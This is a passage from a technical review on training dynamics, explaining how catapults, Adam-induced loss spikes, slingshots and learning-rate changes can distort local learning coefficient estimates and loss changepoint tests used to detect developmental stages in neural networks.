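The −4ηr term changes sign whenever r does, so much of it cancels over two steps. The other term lowers k at every step while ηk is below 4 and raises it when ηk is above 4. This term grows with the square of the error, so it is tiny at first, and the loss has to rise before the curvature falls much. At the threshold, where ηk = 2, the net change in k over two steps is about −4η(1 + η²)r² for small r.

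The difference between the squared weights, d = w₁² − w₂², shows why the fall in curvature lasts:

new d = (1 − η²r²) × d

This imbalance shrinks quickly when the error is large and barely changes when the error is small. On the valley floor, k equals √(4 + d²), so a smaller imbalance means lower curvature. The imbalance does not grow back once the error is small again.

Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, reports a run of this model with a learning rate of 0.95, which puts the threshold at 2.11. The weights started near 1.6 and 0.4, where the curvature k was 2.74. The loss rose tenfold in two steps, from 0.064 to 0.66, and then decayed. The curvature oscillated and settled at 2.01, just below the threshold.

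The following values come from the formulas above, starting at exactly 1.6 and 0.4, so they differ slightly from the published ones.

| Step | Error r | Loss | k | Imbalance d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.36 | 0.065 | 2.72 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 3.91 | 2.12 |
| 2 | −1.14 | 0.64 | 1.35 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.013 | 2.34 | −0.22 |
| 4 | −0.17 | 0.015 | 1.67 | −0.21 |

The curvature rises on the first step because the error is negative. By step 3, the imbalance is almost gone, and the weights later settle where k is about 2.01. With infinitely small steps, the imbalance would have stayed at 2.40 and k would have ended at 3.12.

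Both runs end with w₁w₂ = 1, so the two networks give the same output for every input. The catapult lowered the final curvature by about a third, but a stage boundary drawn from that drop would be an optimizer artifact. The exact LLC is 1/2 everywhere on the valley floor, so the catapult does not change its final value.

### Catapults in wider networks

The catapult comes from Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*. Their simplest model has n hidden units, one training example and a target of 0. With output f and curvature λ, its exact update rules are

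new f = f × (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n)

new λ = λ − (ηf²/n) × (4 − ηλ)

With a target of 0, the term that changes sign disappears, so while ηλ is below 4 the curvature can only fall. Its change at each step is divided by n, so it hardly moves until f² is comparable to n. Since f grows exponentially, this takes a number of steps proportional to log n. If ηλ is 3, for instance, f doubles in size at each step, so in a network of width 1,000 it grows from 1 to about √1000, or 32, in five steps. Lewkowycz and colleagues expect the catapult to happen within roughly the first 100 steps in practical networks.

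The same pattern appeared in deep fully connected, convolutional and residual networks trained with squared error. Below a learning rate of 2/λ, with λ measured at initialization, the loss fell without a catapult. Above that rate, the loss rose before falling, and training ended in flatter minima. The simple model diverges above 4/λ, but networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, could be trained at rates up to about 12/λ.

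A large learning rate doesn't guarantee a catapult. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Good regularity creates large learning rate implicit biases*, compared loss functions with the same minima that grew at different speeds away from them. Some produced catapults, while others produced none from similar starting points, even at a learning rate above the usual threshold. In neural networks, the choice of loss and activation function also affected whether catapults occurred. Batch normalization, which rescales a layer's activations using statistics of the current batch, could restore catapults where they had vanished.

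### Catapults with random batches

With full-batch gradient descent at a constant learning rate, a catapult usually appears as one large spike early in training. Training on random batches can produce many spikes, because each batch has its own curvature, and a learning rate that is safe for the average batch may be too high for an unusual one.

In *Catapults in SGD*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this on small networks. In one experiment, each batch held a single example, and the learning rate was above the threshold for only one example in the dataset. The loss spiked only when that example came up. They then trained three kinds of network on 128 images from CIFAR-10 with batches of 32. In 94.7 to 97.3 percent of the steps where the training loss rose, the learning rate was above the current batch's threshold. These percentages do not measure how often the learning rate exceeded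 the threshold without a rise in loss.

They measured curvature using the *tangent kernel*. This matrix holds, for every pair of training examples, the inner product of the gradients of the network's outputs with respect to the weights. Its largest eigenvalue closely tracks the sharpness. In their runs, this eigenvalue dropped sharply at each spike and mostly rose or stayed level between spikes.

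The rise in loss came almost entirely from the top eigenvector of the kernel, while the loss in the other directions kept falling nearly monotonically. The loss returned to its earlier level after only a few steps because the error changes fastest along directions of high curvature and progress in the other directions wasn't lost.

A scheduled rise in the learning rate can also set off catapults. Zhu and colleagues produced several in one full-batch run by repeatedly raising the rate above the current threshold. Each catapult lowered the curvature, so the network ended up training at a rate that would have made it diverge at the start. Spikes also appeared as the rate rose in a cyclical schedule. In such runs, the schedule change causes the spike, so the two are not independent reasons to distrust a boundary.

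#### Do catapults change what the network learns?

Zhu and colleagues argue that catapults help networks find useful features. They measured how closely the input directions that most affect the network's output align with those that most affect the true function's output, where 1 is a perfect match. On one synthetic task, reducing the batch size from the full 2,000 examples to 5 raised the alignment from 0.81 to 0.95 and cut the test loss from 0.74 to 0.42. Smaller batches also produced more catapults.

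Smaller batches also add gradient noise, which could have improved the features without any catapults. When Zhu and colleagues reduced the learning rate until catapults should no longer occur, batch size made little difference. But a lower learning rate also reduces the effect of noise, so this control doesn't rule noise out. Their full-batch runs are better evidence because they had no batch noise, and alignment and test performance still improved as the number of catapults grew. However, the learning rate also differed between these runs. The benefit was smaller on tasks where the true function depended on every direction in the input.

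If this account is right, some catapults are induced transitions, because the network relies on different features of its input afterwards. A drop in curvature isn't enough to identify them, since curvature also drops in the two-weight model, where the output ends up the same.

#### How likely a spike is

A catapult under random batches depends on the order in which the examples arrive. Gess and Heydecker (2026), in *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, calculated the odds for a shallow network trained on one random example at a time, with a target of 0 for every example. If example i is the number sᵢ, training on it multiplies the output by about 1 − ηλsᵢ². The size of the output after many steps is therefore a product of random factors, and its logarithm is a sum. The average change in the logarithm per step is

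G = Σ pᵢ log |1 − ηλsᵢ²|

where pᵢ is the probability of drawing example i. If G is positive, the output tends to grow, and a large spike is almost certain. If G is negative but at least one example has a factor larger than 1 in size, a spike needs an unlucky run of examples. If no example has such a factor, spikes cannot occur.

One of their cases has two examples, s = 1 with probability 0.6 and s = 3 with probability 0.4. At a learning rate of 0.3 and a curvature of 4/3, the first multiplies the output's size by 0.6 and the second by 2.6. G is about 0.076, so the run will almost certainly spike. Full-batch training would converge without a spike at the same settings, because it spikes only above a curvature of about 1.59. In other cases the reverse happens, so full-batch sharpness alone does not predict whether a small-batch run will spike.

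Even if G is negative, the probability of a large spike falls only as a power of the network's width. In one example with a width of 10¹², the probability is still about 25 percent. Higher curvature can also make spikes rarer. In the same example, the exponent that governs the probability is smallest at a curvature of 3.14/η and larger at both 2.60/η and 3.95/η.

In these models, the probability that curvature falls by a large amount while the output stays small decreases exponentially with a power of the width. In a wide network, a large drop in curvature therefore almost always comes with a loss spike. For detectors, this means that a changepoint in the loss near such a drop doesn't independently confirm a new stage. Every target in these models is 0, so the drop doesn't reflect the learning of anything more complicated.

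Gess and Heydecker proved this for linear networks and, under a special initialization, for ReLU networks. Their models have no progressive sharpening, which can raise curvature in real networks without a spike. In the ReLU version, a spike can reduce the curvature for positive inputs and increase it for negative ones, so the overall sharpness need not drop.

#### The trace in a detector's curve

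An isolated catapult leaves a step down in the sharpness curve. If progressive sharpening then raises the curvature again, the step becomes a trough, where the plateau rule would mark a boundary. Frequent catapults produce a sawtooth, which a detector may smooth into a plateau near the threshold.

Checkpoints saved 5,000 steps apart will probably miss a catapult that lasts ten steps, but the sharpness curve may still show the drop. In that case, researchers can identify the cause only from the training log.

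### Spikes under Adam

Adam can produce a spike even if the loss landscape has the same curvature everywhere. The reason is its *second-moment estimate*, v, a running average of each weight's squared gradient g²:

new v = β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Adam divides each update by √v. As training converges, gradients can shrink much faster than v, which falls by at most a fraction 1 − β₂ per step. At the common setting β₂ = 0.999, v takes at least 693 steps to halve. As v falls, dividing by √v enlarges Adam's effective steps until they overshoot.

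Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, demonstrated this on the loss ½w², whose curvature is always 1. With β₁ = 0.9 and no weight decay, the threshold formula for Adam in the previous section predicts that training becomes unstable when η/√v reaches 2 × 19 = 38. In their runs, spikes began at about that value for learning rates from 0.001 to 1. A lower learning rate only delayed the spike, because v had to fall further before η/√v reached the threshold.

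With β₂ = 0.99, the loss began to rise at step 782. At first, the gradient was far too small to affect v, so v kept falling and the instability grew worse. The gradient eventually became large enough to push v up, which shortened the steps, and the loss began to fall again at step 845. With β₂ = 0.9, v responded quickly enough to prevent a large spike, and the loss rose only slightly and oscillated.

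The plain Hessian is constant throughout this example, so a detector that tracks sharpness would show a flat line rather than the lasting drop that follows a catapult.

#### Crossing the threshold without a spike

In a network, the preconditioned sharpness can exceed the threshold for some time before the loss rises, because the unstable direction may account for only a tiny part of the error while the loss falls in every other direction. A spike begins once the gradient lines up with the unstable direction. Bai and colleagues therefore measured the curvature along the gradient, after Adam's rescaling, and compared it with the threshold.

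They trained a fully connected network on a function with a 50-dimensional input. The largest preconditioned eigenvalue crossed the threshold at epoch 179, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. The curvature along the gradient crossed it at epoch 184, when the loss began to rise. The loss started falling again at epoch 206. Adam adds a small constant, ε, to √v before dividing. Raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 0.1 at epoch 184 removed the spike.

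Farid reports a related result for plain gradient descent. In a small transformer trained on full batches, two to six Hessian eigenvalues exceeded the threshold of 2/η at each measured step, and the sharpness was 5 to 14 percent above it. The average curvature along the weight update matched the threshold almost exactly, and training did not diverge. Sharpness slightly above 2/η is therefore poor evidence that a spike is under way.

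Bai and colleagues found the same pattern in a convolutional network trained on 50 CIFAR-10 images as in the fully connected network. The loss spiked three times, and the plain sharpness stayed below the threshold while the preconditioned sharpness rose past it. In a transformer with about 10 million parameters, trained on artificial sequences, the loss spiked seven times. Before each spike, v in several parts of the network shrank at each step to about 0.999 times its previous value, a factor close to β₂.

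In the transformer, the curvature along the gradient sometimes crossed the threshold briefly without causing a spike. A stricter rule, requiring three consecutive steps above the threshold, matched all seven spikes. Bai and colleagues designed this rule after looking at the same run, so the match needs confirmation on other runs. They acknowledge that changes in the loss landscape and in Adam's rescaling may both contribute to spikes in larger models, where tracking Hessian eigenvalues takes too much compute.

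#### What remains after an Adam spike

The same mechanism can have very different outcomes. Bai and colleagues trained transformers to find marked items in sequences, using 1,800 training and 200 test examples, and sorted the loss spikes by what happened to the training and test losses.

- After a *neutral* spike, both losses went back to falling as before.
- Before a *beneficial* spike, the training loss was very low and the test loss high. Afterwards, the test loss fell quickly.
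- After a *malignant* spike, the training loss recovered but the test loss stopped improving.
- After a *catastrophic* spike, neither loss recovered.

In all four cases, the curvature along the gradient exceeded the threshold. The curvature at the onset of a spike therefore shows that training became unstable, but not whether the network will work differently afterwards. A beneficial spike may be an induced transition, but a single run can't show whether the test loss would have fallen without the spike.

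### Instabilities in language-model pretraining

Two other kinds of instability come from *logits*, the raw scores that a softmax function turns into probabilities. Farid credits Wortsman and colleagues (2023) with reproducing both in small models. The first occurs when the attention logits grow until attention concentrates on very few positions. These logits determine how much each position in a text draws on the others. The second occurs when the output logits diverge. These determine the probability of each possible next token.

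The output logits can drift together because a softmax depends only on the differences between them. Adding 100 to every logit, for example, leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged. Many developers therefore add a penalty on the log of the softmax's denominator to limit this drift.

The drift is harmless in exact arithmetic, but training uses rounded numbers. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, neighbouring values between 256 and 512 are 2 apart. Two logits of 300.4 and 300.9 would both become 300, and the difference between their probabilities would vanish. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) reports that limited precision can turn this harmless growth into a training failure. These spikes build up slowly and appear only after long training, even in architectures that mostly avoid faster spikes.

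*The Role of Quantization* also distinguishes the trigger of a spike from the instability that makes the model susceptible to it. In an earlier experiment, in 2023, replaying the batches from around a spike did not reproduce it when training started from a different checkpoint, so the data alone were not enough to cause the spike.

Evidence from large training runs does not yet show which mechanism most often causes loss spikes. *K2-V2* (2025), the training report of an open language model, attributes spikes in such models largely to aggressive learning-rate schedules and the lag in Adam's running averages. This explanation fits the experiments of Bai and colleagues, but it is a general one and not based on measurements of each spike. Farid considers it an open question whether spikes in large pretraining runs are catapults.

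The timing of spikes also varies between models. The developers of K2-V2 flagged a spike whenever a score for how far the loss departed from its recent history exceeded 5. The vast majority of spikes came in the first 40 percent of training, although a severe one appeared around step 464,000. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers a later family of models, applies the same score and finds that spikes continue much later into training. In its 32-billion-parameter model, only 52 percent of spikes fell in the first 40 percent of training, compared with the 40 percent expected if they were spread evenly. An analyst therefore can't assume that a boundary late in training is free of spikes.

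Gradient norms gave little warning of loss spikes in K2-Horizon, so an analyst who has only a gradient-norm log may miss an approaching instability. The published loss curve can be misleading too. The developers of K2-V2 returned to an earlier checkpoint after wide, damaging spikes, and their curve of the final run omits the stretches that these restarts erased.

Sometimes the loss jumps and stays high. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes such "irreversible steps" in MIST, a family of models trained on molecules. Training continued, but the loss did not recover without intervention, and the model failed to converge. The jumps did not occur in models with fewer than 10 layers, and they came earlier with smaller batches. A much lower learning rate prevented them but slowed training and led to a higher final loss.

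A jump from which the loss doesn't recover isn't a loss spike as defined here, but a changepoint test would still mark it. It could count as a stage boundary if the network computed its outputs differently afterwards, even though the network got worse.

### Slingshots and grokking

Whether a spike can start a new stage has come up most directly in work on *grokking*, in which a network first memorizes its training examples while performing poorly on new ones. It begins to generalize much later, often after many thousands of steps with very low training loss.

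Thilak and colleagues (2022) noticed repeated spikes late in such runs when they used adaptive optimizers such as Adam. They called the pattern a *slingshot*. Training alternates between calm and unstable periods, and the weights of the last layer grow in cycles. In their experiments without explicit regularization, such as weight decay, generalization almost always began at the onset of a slingshot and did not appear in runs without one. They proposed that the instability helps the network generalize.

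If they are right, the boundary between memorizing and generalizing is an induced transition. The network does acquire a new ability, but the optimizer determines when. The beneficial spikes that Bai and colleagues describe follow the same sequence, with low training loss before the spike and falling test loss after it.

Other experiments show that slingshots are not necessary for grokking. Gromov (2023) obtained delayed generalization on modular arithmetic (addition and similar operations on numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock) with plain gradient descent and no regularization. Plain gradient descent has no second-moment estimate that could fall behind the gradients. In informal experiments with AdamW, raising the learning rate to 0.005 stopped repeated spikes in a small network and made it converge faster.

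These results show that grokking can happen without a slingshot, but in runs that have one, the slingshot could still determine when grokking happens. Both tend to occur after the network has fitted its training data almost perfectly, when gradients are tiny, so they could also share a cause. In that case, the spike would often precede generalization without helping to cause it.

*The Role of Quantization* (2026) traces slingshots to numerical errors in the gradient of the softmax loss. Such an error can arise because the gradient with respect to the correct answer's logit is that answer's probability minus 1, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds a probability within about 0.00000003 of 1 to exactly 1. The gradient for the correct answer then becomes zero, while the tiny gradients for the wrong answers remain, so the gradients no longer sum to zero.

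The same work found abnormal growth of the logits in GPT-style language models but no slingshot spikes, so findings about slingshots in small grokking experiments may not apply to language-model pretraining. If rounding errors cause slingshots, repeating a run in 64-bit arithmetic should remove or delay them. Comparing when the two runs generalize would then show whether the slingshots had affected the timing.

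### What each kind of spike leaves behind

The durations in the table come from the small models and networks described above. They show the order of magnitude and would differ in other runs.

| Event | What recovers | What stays changed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catapult with full batches | Training loss; in the two-weight model, also the output | Curvature is lower | Two steps to the peak with two weights; proportional to log(width) in wide networks |
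| Catapult with random batches | Training loss | Curvature is lower, unless sharpening raises it again; the features used may change | A few steps |
| Adam spike on a quadratic | Loss | Nothing in the landscape | 63 steps of rising loss |
| Adam spike in a network | Usually training loss | Test loss may improve, stall or be unaffected | 22 epochs of rising loss in one fully connected network |
| Irreversible step | Nothing without intervention | Training loss stays high | Until someone corrects the run |
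| Slingshot | Training loss | The network may generalize afterwards, but whether the spike causes this is disputed | Repeated cycles late in training |

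## Why estimates of the local learning coefficient move with the learning rate

The exact local learning coefficient (LLC) depends only on the shape of the loss around a minimum, which the learning rate does not alter. Changing the learning rate can still change LLC estimates, in two ways. Training may reach a different minimum with a different LLC. The estimate can also change when the minimum stays the same, because the estimator treats every checkpoint as if it were at a minimum, while the learning rate affects how far gradient noise keeps the weights from that minimum.

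### Higher learning rates lead to solutions with lower estimates

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with stochastic gradient descent and varied three training settings one at a time. A higher learning rate, smaller batches, and more momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, each lowered the estimated LLC. The runs with lower estimates also had higher test accuracy.

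| Setting varied | Values | Held fixed | Training steps | Steps between estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.005, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | Batch size 512, no momentum | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| Batch size | 16, 32, 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 | Learning rate 0.01, no momentum | 100,000 | 2,500 |
| Momentum | 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 | Learning rate 0.05, batch size 512 | 20,000 | 1,000 |

They ran each setting with five random seeds, and the learning-rate and batch-size results looked very similar when they added momentum of 0.9. They show the differences only as plotted curves. Nobody knows the true LLC of ResNet18, so they compare runs with each other and do not interpret the absolute values.

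All three changes increase the effect of gradient noise. With momentum of 0.9, for instance, updates in a steady direction grow to ten times their normal size, much as if the learning rate were ten times higher. The results therefore fit the idea that noisier training settles in wider basins.

Displacement from the minimum probably explains little of the difference late in training, because the training loss reached zero in most runs. The loss cannot be negative, so a sample's loss can be lower than the checkpoint's by at most the checkpoint's own loss. Displacement can therefore lower the estimate by at most nβ times the training loss. With 50,000 training images and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 4,620. Displacement could then lower the estimate by at most 4.6 at a training loss of 0.001, but by up to 2,310 at a loss of 0.5, earlier in training.

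Some of the late difference could still come from curvature. In the learning-rate experiment, Lau and colleagues ran the sampler for 3,000 updates with a step size of 0.0000002 and used only the last tenth of the samples. On a quadratic, a direction with a curvature of 1 would by then have reached about 93 percent of its full contribution of 1/2, but one with a curvature of 0.1 would have reached only about 23 percent. If a higher learning rate leads to a flatter minimum, the estimate can therefore fall even if the exact LLC is the same.

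These experiments compare separate runs with different learning rates. They do not show whether lowering the rate late in a run moves the network to a solution with a higher LLC, or how long that would take.

### How a displaced checkpoint changes the estimate

Take a single weight w with loss ½hw². The minimum is at 0 and the exact LLC is 1/2. Suppose gradient noise has left the checkpoint at w = a, and let K = nβh. The sampler then draws weights with a probability proportional to

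exp(−(K/2)w² − (γ/2)(w − a)²)

This is a normal distribution. The loss pulls the samples towards 0 with strength K, while localization pulls them towards the checkpoint with strength γ. Their mean is therefore γa/(K + γ), between 0 and the checkpoint, and their variance is 1/(K + γ).

The average sampled loss is h/2 times the sum of the squared mean and the variance. Subtracting the checkpoint's loss, ha²/2, and multiplying by nβ gives

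estimate = K/(2(K + γ)) − (Ka²/2) × (1 − (γ/(K + γ))²)

The first term comes from the spread of the samples, which raises their average loss. The second comes from their drift towards the minimum, which lowers the average loss. If the checkpoint is at the minimum, a is 0 and so is the second term.

In the earlier example of excess loss, where curvature and gradient-noise variance both equal 1, the mean of a² is 0.0526 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.0050 at a learning rate of 0.01. With nβ = 20 and γ = 10, lowering the learning rate raises the average estimate from −0.13 to 0.29, while the exact LLC stays at 0.5. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

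The size of the shift is nβ times the change in excess loss, times a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on localization (8/9 here). If a network's loss is a sum over many such directions, the shifts add up.

After a sudden cut in the learning rate, the excess loss in this example settles within a few hundred steps. If the checkpoints are thousands of steps apart, the estimated LLC appears to jump and then level off, and the plateau rule could mark a boundary there. According to the results of Lau and colleagues, a move to a solution typical of lower learning rates would also raise the estimate, so the direction of the jump would not be enough to identify its cause.

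A checkpoint can also be displaced without any gradient noise. In another experiment, Lau and colleagues penalised the squared weights during training and found that stronger penalties gave lower estimates. Their sampler used the loss without the penalty. A network at the exact minimum of its penalised loss would generally not be at a minimum of the sampler's loss, so displacement may account for part of the drop.

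### What stronger localization costs

A larger γ keeps the samples closer to the checkpoint, so they drift less towards the minimum. The table applies the formula to the same example, again with nβ = 20.

| γ | Estimate at learning rate 0.1 | Estimate at learning rate 0.01 | Shift | Estimate without displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.03 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 10 | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
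| 100 | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | −0.011 | 0.008 | 0.018 | 0.010 |

Stronger localization reduces the shift, but it reduces the estimate itself proportionally more. Raising γ from 0 to 1,000 shrinks the shift by a factor of about 26 and the estimate for an undisplaced checkpoint by a factor of 51, so the shift roughly doubles relative to that estimate.

Strong localization also makes the estimate depend on curvature. If γ is much larger than K, the first term of the formula is close to nβh/(2γ), so its sum over all directions is proportional to the trace of the Hessian. With γ = 100, tripling the curvature from 1 to 3 raises the undisplaced estimate from 0.08 to 0.19, although the exact LLC is still 0.5. In the language models of Yano and colleagues, learning-rate decay raised the trace two- to threefold, so a strongly localized estimate could rise during decay even if every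 checkpoint were at a minimum.

Lau and colleagues warn that a large γ can overwhelm the gradient of the loss and make the sampler insensitive to the local landscape. When the sampler drifts into regions of lower loss or becomes unstable, they recommend a γ between 1 and 10, smaller steps, and longer chains. Much of this advice comes from *deep linear networks*, which multiply weight matrices with no nonlinear function between them.

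Lowering nβ reduces the shift more effectively. Dividing both nβ and γ by ten in the example, to 2 and 1, gives estimates of 0.29 and 0.33 at the two learning rates, so the shift falls from 0.42 to 0.04. The undisplaced estimate remains 0.33. But the samples spread about three times as far from their mean. This makes no difference on a quadratic, but in a real network the samples may reach places where the loss has a different shape.

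### The size of the shift in a published run

For the two-layer language model of Hoogland and colleagues, nβ was about 21.7. The loss gap is the average sampled loss minus the checkpoint's loss. Dividing the change in the estimated LLC over a stage by 21.7 gives the corresponding change in this gap. The table shows the result for each of the five stages in the first version of their paper, with losses in nats (natural-log units). Hoogland and colleagues do not report the values in the fourth column, which are calculated from their published values.

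| Stage | Steps | Change in estimated LLC | Equivalent change in loss gap | Measured change in test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | +26.4 | 1.22 | −2.33 |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | +22.5 | 1.04 | −1.22 |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | −1.57 | 0.07 | −0.18 |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | +8.62 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| 5 | 17,000–50,000 | +1.77 | 0.08 | −0.34 |

A shift of about 0.07 nats could account for the whole LLC change in the third stage. The second stage would need a shift of about 1 nat, which is most of the fall in test loss during that stage, so displacement is unlikely to explain its LLC change. Displacement could much more easily produce the small changes in the third and fifth stages.

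Excess loss could plausibly change by 0.07 nats during learning-rate decay. Validation loss differed by 0.071 between Yano and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter models trained with and without decay. However, those models were several hundred times larger than the one Hoogland and colleagues studied, and excess loss may not explain the whole difference.

Because of localization, the required change in excess loss is larger than the table's figures. Hoogland and colleagues give the localization strength γ as 100 in their text and 200 in their list of settings. With γ = 100, about 90 percent of a change in excess loss along a direction with a curvature of 10 reaches the estimate, but only about a third does along a direction with a curvature of 1. If all directions had a curvature of 1, the third stage would need a change of about 0.22 nats.

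The language model was trained without a learning-rate scheduler, so a scheduled change in the learning rate can't explain the third stage. Excess loss can still vary at a constant learning rate because it also depends on gradient noise, which changes during training. But it could have lowered the estimate of the local learning coefficient only by rising while the total loss fell.

The LLC is also not the only evidence for the third stage. During the third and fourth stages, two attention heads, which are components that draw information from other positions in the text, increasingly attended to the previous token. These heads later formed part of the mechanism that lets the model continue repeated sequences. This is evidence that the model's computation changed around that time, even if displacement contributed to the fall in the LLC.

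Loss spikes can cause shifts of similar size. For a checkpoint saved while the loss is 0.1 nats above its usual level, the displacement could lower the estimate by up to 2.2 at the same nβ, which is more than the whole change in the third stage.

### Evidence that estimates work away from minima

Hoogland and colleagues found stable estimates under strong localization, but they call it surprising that the method works far from a minimum. They suggest that the estimator may be measuring the LLC of a different function, one that has a critical point, where the slope is zero, at the current weights.

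They recommend the smallest γ that keeps the samples from escaping to a better minimum. They tune the sampler on the final checkpoint and then check the settings on some earlier ones. They also plot the running estimate against the number of sampler updates to find chains that diverge, escape or fail to converge.

These checks would miss the displacement error on a quadratic. A quadratic has only one minimum, so the samples cannot escape to another, and the running estimate settles at a stable but wrong value. Repeating the training run does not remove the error. Hoogland and colleagues found the first four stages of the language model in all five of their runs, which makes random noise an unlikely cause, but runs with the same training settings could all share the same systematic shift.

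Their regression network suggests that the estimates reflect more than curvature. Its estimated LLC kept rising after the trace and largest eigenvalue of the Hessian began to fall around step 20,000. It did so even though the sampler settings gave the loss and the localization equal strength in a direction with a curvature of 1, so such a direction contributed only 1/4 to the estimate.

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, where the true learning coefficient is known. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters, including at weights that stochastic gradient descent had found. However, the training targets contained almost no noise. If a network can fit every example exactly, each example's gradient is zero at the minimum, so random batches add no gradient noise there. The tests therefore show little about networks that gradient noise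 keeps away from a minimum.

#### A partial theory for language models

*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) offers a partial explanation of why estimates can be reliable away from a minimum. It breaks the statistics of text into patterns called *modes*, such as one word often following another, and ranks them by strength. Removing the weak modes gives a simplified version of the data. A network that has not yet learned the weak modes may be at a minimum of the loss on the simplified data, even if not on the real data.

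They prove that the LLC estimates on the two versions of the data are close if the difference between the versions has little effect on the model's gradients and average log-probabilities, and if the loss and its gradient change at a limited rate as the weights move. The theorem requires nβM to be less than γ, where M is the limit on how fast the gradient changes.

In the one-weight example, M is the curvature h, so the theorem requires K to be smaller than γ. The estimate is then below 1/4 even for an undisplaced checkpoint, although the exact value is 1/2. For the language model of Hoogland and colleagues, with γ = 100, the curvature would have to stay below about 4.6 everywhere the sampler visits.

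The theorem covers checkpoints that are away from a minimum because the network has not learned weak patterns. It does not correct for gradient noise. If noise displaces the weights from the minimum on the simplified data, the estimates on both versions of the data contain nearly the same error, so they can still agree.

#### Other ways to handle displacement

One way to choose γ is to look for a range in which the estimate hardly depends on it. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) does this for small transformers that sort lists. The check can reveal localization that is too strong, but it can miss displacement. In the one-weight example at a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate stops changing with γ near γ = 18, where it is −0.15 instead of 0.5. An analyst could recognize a negative estimate as wrong, but a smaller displacement can leave an estimate that is positive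 and still too low.

Another option is to replace the loss with a function that always has its minimum at the checkpoint. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the divergence is taken between the checkpoint's predictions and those of nearby weights, it is zero at the checkpoint and cannot be lower anywhere else. The method therefore needs no localization term for networks far from a minimum of the loss.

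In the one-weight example, the equivalent change is to replace ½hw² with ½h(w − a)². This removes the displacement term, so without localization the estimate is 1/2 at both learning rates. The estimate then measures how easily the weights can change without changing the predictions, rather than without raising the loss. It would still change if a different learning rate led to a different solution.

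### An informal test without a transition

A 2026 forum post described an informal test of whether the LLC tracks the formation of new structure. The test used a *toy model of superposition*, a small network that learns to compress several features of its input into fewer dimensions. The event of interest was a jump from about 1.81 to 2.00 in the effective rank of the weight matrix, which measures how many dimensions the network uses.

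Only about 25 percent of 20 runs that differed only in random seed showed a clear plateau and jump. In those runs, the estimated LLC was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points of the same run. The jump came much later than the point at which the network began to represent individual features, around step 700.

The author then varied how often each feature was absent from the input. With features absent 30 percent of the time, the network kept exactly two features and went through no transition. Yet the LLC drifted about three times as much over training as in the standard setting, where features were absent 70 percent of the time.

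In this model, a large change in the estimated LLC was not enough to identify a transition. The comparison does not isolate the cause of the drift, because features that appear more often can also change the size of the loss and the gradient noise. The author did not vary the learning rate, so the test is not direct evidence that optimizer events caused the drift.

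## Why loss changepoints and output trajectories move with the learning rate

Loss changepoints and output trajectories don't require a sampler, so they avoid the estimation problems of the local learning coefficient, but the learning rate still affects both. A changepoint test can mark a fall in excess loss as a stage boundary. An output trajectory can have smooth turning points even if the outputs drift at random, and the schedule then partly determines when those turning points occur.

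### How a changepoint test decides

The simplest test compares the average loss before and after a candidate step. If the noise is independent from point to point with standard deviation σ, and there are m logged points on each side, the test computes

z = drop in average loss / (σ√(2/m))

In the earlier example of excess loss, cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the loss by about 0.024 without moving the minimum. Suppose the noise is 0.02 per logged point and there are 50 points on each side. The denominator is then 0.004, and z is 6. If the loss had not changed, a z-score of that size would occur about twice in a billion tests. Trying all 99 possible splits raises the chance to at most 2 in 10 million. The test therefore detects a boundary where the loss did change but the network learned nothing.

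A curve can contain several changes. PELT, short for "pruned exact linear time", finds the set of changepoints that minimizes

Σ (squared error within each segment / σ²) + penalty × number of changepoints

For each logged point t, the algorithm finds the lowest penalized error for dividing the curve up to t. It tries each earlier point s as the last changepoint and adds the lowest penalized error up to s, the error of fitting one average from s to t, and one penalty. If the first two terms add up to more than the lowest penalized error up to t, s can't be the best last changepoint for any later point either, so the algorithm discards it, which saves time without changing the answer.

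Splitting the example curve at the drop lowers the error term by z², or 36. A common penalty for adding a changepoint is 2 log n for n logged points, which is 9.2 for 100 points and 18.4 for 10,000. The reduction exceeds both penalties, so PELT would report the boundary in either case. Even at the higher penalty, 26 points on each side of the drop would be enough for PELT to report it.

A smooth schedule can also produce a boundary, because an algorithm that fits constant levels has to represent a gradual decline as a series of steps. Suppose a cosine decay spreads the same drop over 1,000 logged points and the loss is otherwise flat. The best single split is halfway through the decay, with a z-score of about 12, although nothing sudden happens there.

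#### Correlated noise, smoothing and log time

The z-score of 6 assumes independent noise. Random batches are nearly independent, but the weights carry over from one step to the next, so the loss can stay high or low for a while. If neighbouring points have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further point, the correct z-score is about 1.6.

A test that ignores the correlation would still compute a z-score of 6. It would also find too many boundaries in flat stretches, where the absolute value of its z-score would exceed 3 about 42 percent of the time instead of 0.3 percent. Estimating the noise from differences between neighbouring points makes this worse, because correlated neighbours differ little. In the example, that method estimates the noise as 0.006 instead of 0.02.

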